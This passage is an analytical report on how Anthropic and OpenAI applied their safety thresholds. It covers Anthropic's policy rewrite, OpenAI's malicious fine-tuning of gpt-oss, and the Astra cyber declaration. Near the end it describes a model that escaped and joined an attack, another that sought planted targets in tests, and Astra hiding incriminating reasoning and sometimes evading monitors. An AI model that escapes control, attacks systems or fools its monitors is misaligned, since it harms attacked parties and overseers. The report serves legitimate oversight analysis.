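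The size of the gap affected how people worked. ASL-3 had given teams a hard target they could reach. With ASL-4, Karnofsky recalls, Anthropic could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

It also affected how people judged the models. He writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines "could be extremely damaging to the company", and he expected the declaration to have little public benefit. He felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wished it weren't in that position.

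Karnofsky's account is the best direct evidence that the incentive to avoid thresholds exists inside a company, since employees rarely volunteer that their employer had a motive to misjudge its own products. But he was also arguing for a new policy, which gave him a reason to say that the old rule distorted judgement. His assurance that the company's judgements were reasonable is harder to accept on his word alone. For Opus 4, at least, Anthropic's conclusion on CBRN-4 was plausible, though it rested on thin evidence.

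### How version 3 removed the implied pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, leaves out the company's earlier description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. As GovAI explains, that language implied that Anthropic would stop if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

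The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical misuse whatever its rivals do, but security that could stop a state from stealing the weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from the stronger standard and could lower it if competitors didn't meet it. Now it starts from a weaker standard and will go further only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

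Anthropic added two kinds of public document, Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and says are not hard commitments. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it would add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. For an ordinary release, the old policy only required Anthropic to share its decision with them.

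Outsiders cannot tell from any of this what would make Anthropic stop. GovAI thinks it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

### Was the rewrite avoidance by another route?

Many critics objected, in effect, that Anthropic had promised to do something very expensive at a threshold, then withdrew the promise when it saw the threshold coming. A company that can do that doesn't need to weaken its tests, because it can measure its models honestly and change what it has to do about the results.

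The timing supports them. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and he did not want to wait longer partly because the last possible moment might come "relatively soon". He also accepts that Anthropic let people believe its commitments were binding, and he takes significant responsibility for the change.

His defence starts from the claim that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity to catch up. He also argues that a pause wouldn't work well as a warning. He expected most people to think Anthropic was raising a false alarm if it paused in what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He allows that a unilateral pause might someday be the best way to sound the alarm, but doesn't think Anthropic should commit to one in advance.

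Anthropic could have kept the old rule until it had to use the exception for irresponsible rivals. Karnofsky thought waiting would teach other developers the worse lesson that a company drops its safety rules as soon as they become inconvenient, and that nobody minds.

As part of his defence, he says he expects Anthropic to describe risks more accurately if an alarming conclusion no longer forces it to stop work. That follows from the comparison above, since a developer facing a smaller A has less reason to keep its estimate of p low. But version 3 makes A smaller by requiring less protection, so an honest finding also leads to less protection. Releasing a model while admitting it is dangerous is more honest than hiding the danger, but the admission makes people safer only if a government, a customer or a rival acts on it.

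GovAI's researchers were at first "rather negative" about version 3 but became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three choices when it could not meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third choice because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

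They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and publishing an alarming Risk Report will not. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own rules without publishing anything in return. They write that if the problem is that acting alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

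They were less alarmed than other critics partly because the promise to pause had never been absolute and had been getting weaker for some time before it was dropped. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival would soon pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

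For weapons, Anthropic's rewrite kept a higher threshold and removed only the pause that came with it, so it was not threshold avoidance in the sense used so far. But the change responded to the same pressure and spared the company the same burden. For AI research, Anthropic also moved the threshold.

### A report in place of a finding

The threshold below AI R&D-5 was AI R&D-4, which a model reached if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Crossing it required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security, which it already had, and to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The main worry was that a model would pursue its own goals while doing the company's research.

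Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It relied heavily on a survey of 18 employees who used the model a lot, none of whom thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it was plausible that models with good supporting software were not far from the threshold.

By Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the formal tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic relied on the staff survey that Mowshowitz criticized to conclude that it had not. This time Anthropic also published a Sabotage Risk Report, in which it assessed whether the model might secretly undermine the company's work and judged the risk very low but not negligible. It had promised such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid repeatedly making difficult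 calls about the threshold.

That is close to precautionary activation. Anthropic did roughly what AI R&D-4 required without finding that the model had reached it, and A was small because the company mainly had to write a document. Yet Karnofsky felt such pressure over AI R&D-5 at the same company, under the same policy. The comparison predicts this contrast, although A can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 was also much closer to AI R&D-4, so p was higher.

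Later that month, version 3 replaced both thresholds with one, set where AI R&D-5 had been. Anthropic thus removed the lower threshold within weeks of becoming unable to show through formal tests that its best model was below it. A suspicious reader could cite this as a strong example of moving a threshold.

The innocent explanation is also strong. Anthropic had already written the report, so dropping the requirement gained it little for Opus 4.6. Version 3 also added a category for "high-stakes sabotage", under which Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. But Anthropic no longer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, as an affirmative case required, and only has to state in a Risk Report how large the risk is. GovAI notes that Anthropic now recommends a "strong argument" at this threshold to the whole industry but has not committed to producing one itself.

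### Models that could not carry guards

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights, on 5 August 2025, 19 days after it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It could not have protected gpt-oss the way it protected ChatGPT agent, because the two-stage monitor and the systems for banning suspicious accounts run on OpenAI's servers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without either, and can train away its refusals.

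Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. For gpt-oss, a High rating would probably have meant keeping the weights private. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology material out of the training data, which is one of the few safeguards that remain in place once the weights are published. But it did not claim that this filtering would make a High model safe to publish.

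OpenAI therefore needed to know what an attacker could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers investigated this. They used a method they called malicious fine-tuning, retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible and then testing the result.

They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code. Finally, they compared the retrained models with OpenAI's o3 and with the best open-weight models from other developers.

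The retrained gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. OpenAI also asked outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, to comment on the method.

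### Evidence or cost?

The evidence explains much of why OpenAI classified the two models differently. OpenAI thought ChatGPT agent was somewhat more capable than o3 and found gpt-oss less capable, so a threshold just above o3 would separate them. The test for gpt-oss was also harder to pass than most. Developers usually try to draw out abilities a model already has, but OpenAI used its own computing power and expertise to give gpt-oss new abilities. If OpenAI had been determined to keep the model below High, it could have chosen an easier test. It had also postponed the release in July to do more safety testing.

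But the argument depends on o3 being safely below High, which OpenAI had never shown. Being worse than a model "on the cusp" is reassuring only if the gap is large.

OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and treated it as High, although it was about as good at biology as o3. OpenAI switched on safeguards it had already built because GPT-5 was near the threshold, whereas being somewhat below o3 was enough for gpt-oss to be released without them.

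If anything, OpenAI should have wanted a wider margin for gpt-oss. A company can add a safeguard to its own service after discovering a mistake, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Future attackers may also have better training methods and tools than OpenAI had in 2025.

The comparison with other open-weight models also does little to show whether gpt-oss reaches the High threshold. OpenAI defines High relative to the tools of 2021, so a model could pass that threshold and still be no better than its competitors. The comparison is a fair argument for releasing gpt-oss, though, because an attacker who already has an equally good model gains little from another.

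The evidence therefore explains fairly well why OpenAI treated gpt-oss differently from ChatGPT agent, but cost better explains why it accepted a smaller margin of doubt for gpt-oss than for GPT-5. The finding may well have been correct, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have accepted the same evidence if it could have added safeguards for a few million dollars.

### Astra

A year later, OpenAI again faced a major setback if it declared a threshold, and this time it did so. On 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

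A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI therefore stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

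OpenAI first described its activation of safeguards for Astra as precautionary, in much the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had answered the question in less than four weeks, while the biological question about Claude Opus 4 had remained open for well over nine months.

Although nobody can ethically test whether a novice could release a pathogen, a company can test a model's hacking ability directly by giving the model a real program in an isolated laboratory and seeing whether it breaks in. OpenAI's experts tested Astra this way on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents.

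After 29 hours, Astra had found unknown flaws in the browser and used them to take control. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and kept the details private.

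The OpenAI system card also compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| The hardest of those attacks (Irregular) | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (Irregular) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Software of the kind that contains OpenAI's own models (OpenAI) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
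| Working out how programs function without their source code, four tries (OpenAI) | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI discounted that result because the model seemed to have memorized some of the flaws during training. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

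These results are much stronger than those in the biological cases, but they did not compel OpenAI to treat the threshold as met. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could have cited Irregular's finding and waited for more evidence, much as OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough.

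### What the declaration cost

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August. A significant number of other Astra jobs were waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost.

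Only part of this can be attributed to the threshold. OpenAI says it took the two-week pause because of the Hugging Face incident in July. The restrictions on Astra that followed the August notice are easier to attribute to the Preparedness Framework. Since the two efforts overlapped and involved much of the same security work, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much extra delay the Critical label caused.

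OpenAI's monitoring requires ongoing computation and staff time. Simple classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat a safeguard. The system pages staff for the most serious alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

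OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the activity it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstated this as "a fifth of the machine", since OpenAI does not monitor everything its computers do. The estimate is close to the 23.7 percent that Anthropic's researchers reported for their early classifier guards, and far more than the 1 percent they later achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI did not plan to pass the cost directly to customers.

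OpenAI at first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. It warned everyone else that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work. Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that this could include long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

In return, OpenAI could point to Astra's better behavior. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The company also recreated conditions like those of the July attack and left tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

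However, the monitoring relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had seen this mainly in tests that called for such behavior, but its most expensive new safeguard may become less reliable as models improve.

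OpenAI also decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". The proposal would add a requirement, whereas Anthropic's rewrite removed one before it applied. But OpenAI was still drafting the new framework in September, and could also soften existing rules in the process.

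### Why did OpenAI declare it?

The test results made a denial harder. OpenAI had to tell the makers of the browser and the operating system about the flaws, so people outside the company would know that something unusual had happened. But this does not explain the first announcement, which OpenAI made after a few days of preliminary results, when saying nothing would have been easiest.

The Hugging Face incident explains that timing better. OpenAI had just seen the consequences of underestimating a model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. Critics were already saying that the July models must have been Critical. If OpenAI had classified Astra, a still more capable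 model, as only High and Astra had then attacked someone, OpenAI would have been in a very bad position with the public, its customers and the courts.

In the comparison, the incident raised H and the share of it that fell on OpenAI. A pandemic would mostly harm other people, and investigators might never trace it to a particular model, but they could easily trace a cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents to the company. The incident also reduced the extra cost of declaring, because OpenAI had to secure its research systems anyway.

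OpenAI could still release the model. Axios reported on 10 August that the company planned to do so eventually, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards did. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had adopted a clause that would let it consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, but OpenAI did not need that clause for this release.

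OpenAI made that judgement itself, and the full report behind it is private. There was also a dispute about who was left to make such judgements. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies. So the Astra case is good evidence that a developer will declare that a model has reached a threshold even when this could delay or block its release, but weaker evidence that it will judge its safeguards strictly when a release depends on them.

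The declaration also did not change OpenAI's view of earlier models. It still described Sol as High, although Sol had taken part in the July attack. The other model involved was unreleased and unnamed, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. If the critics were right about those models, OpenAI had crossed its Critical threshold before the declaration.

Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would pause or slow development "by a significant amount" because of this kind of policy. Astra is the closest counterexample so far. OpenAI stopped work because its framework required it to, but the pause lasted weeks, while the one Karnofsky feared for Anthropic might have lasted years. OpenAI also had a release in sight, and the attack that preceded the pause would have forced much of the same work anyway.
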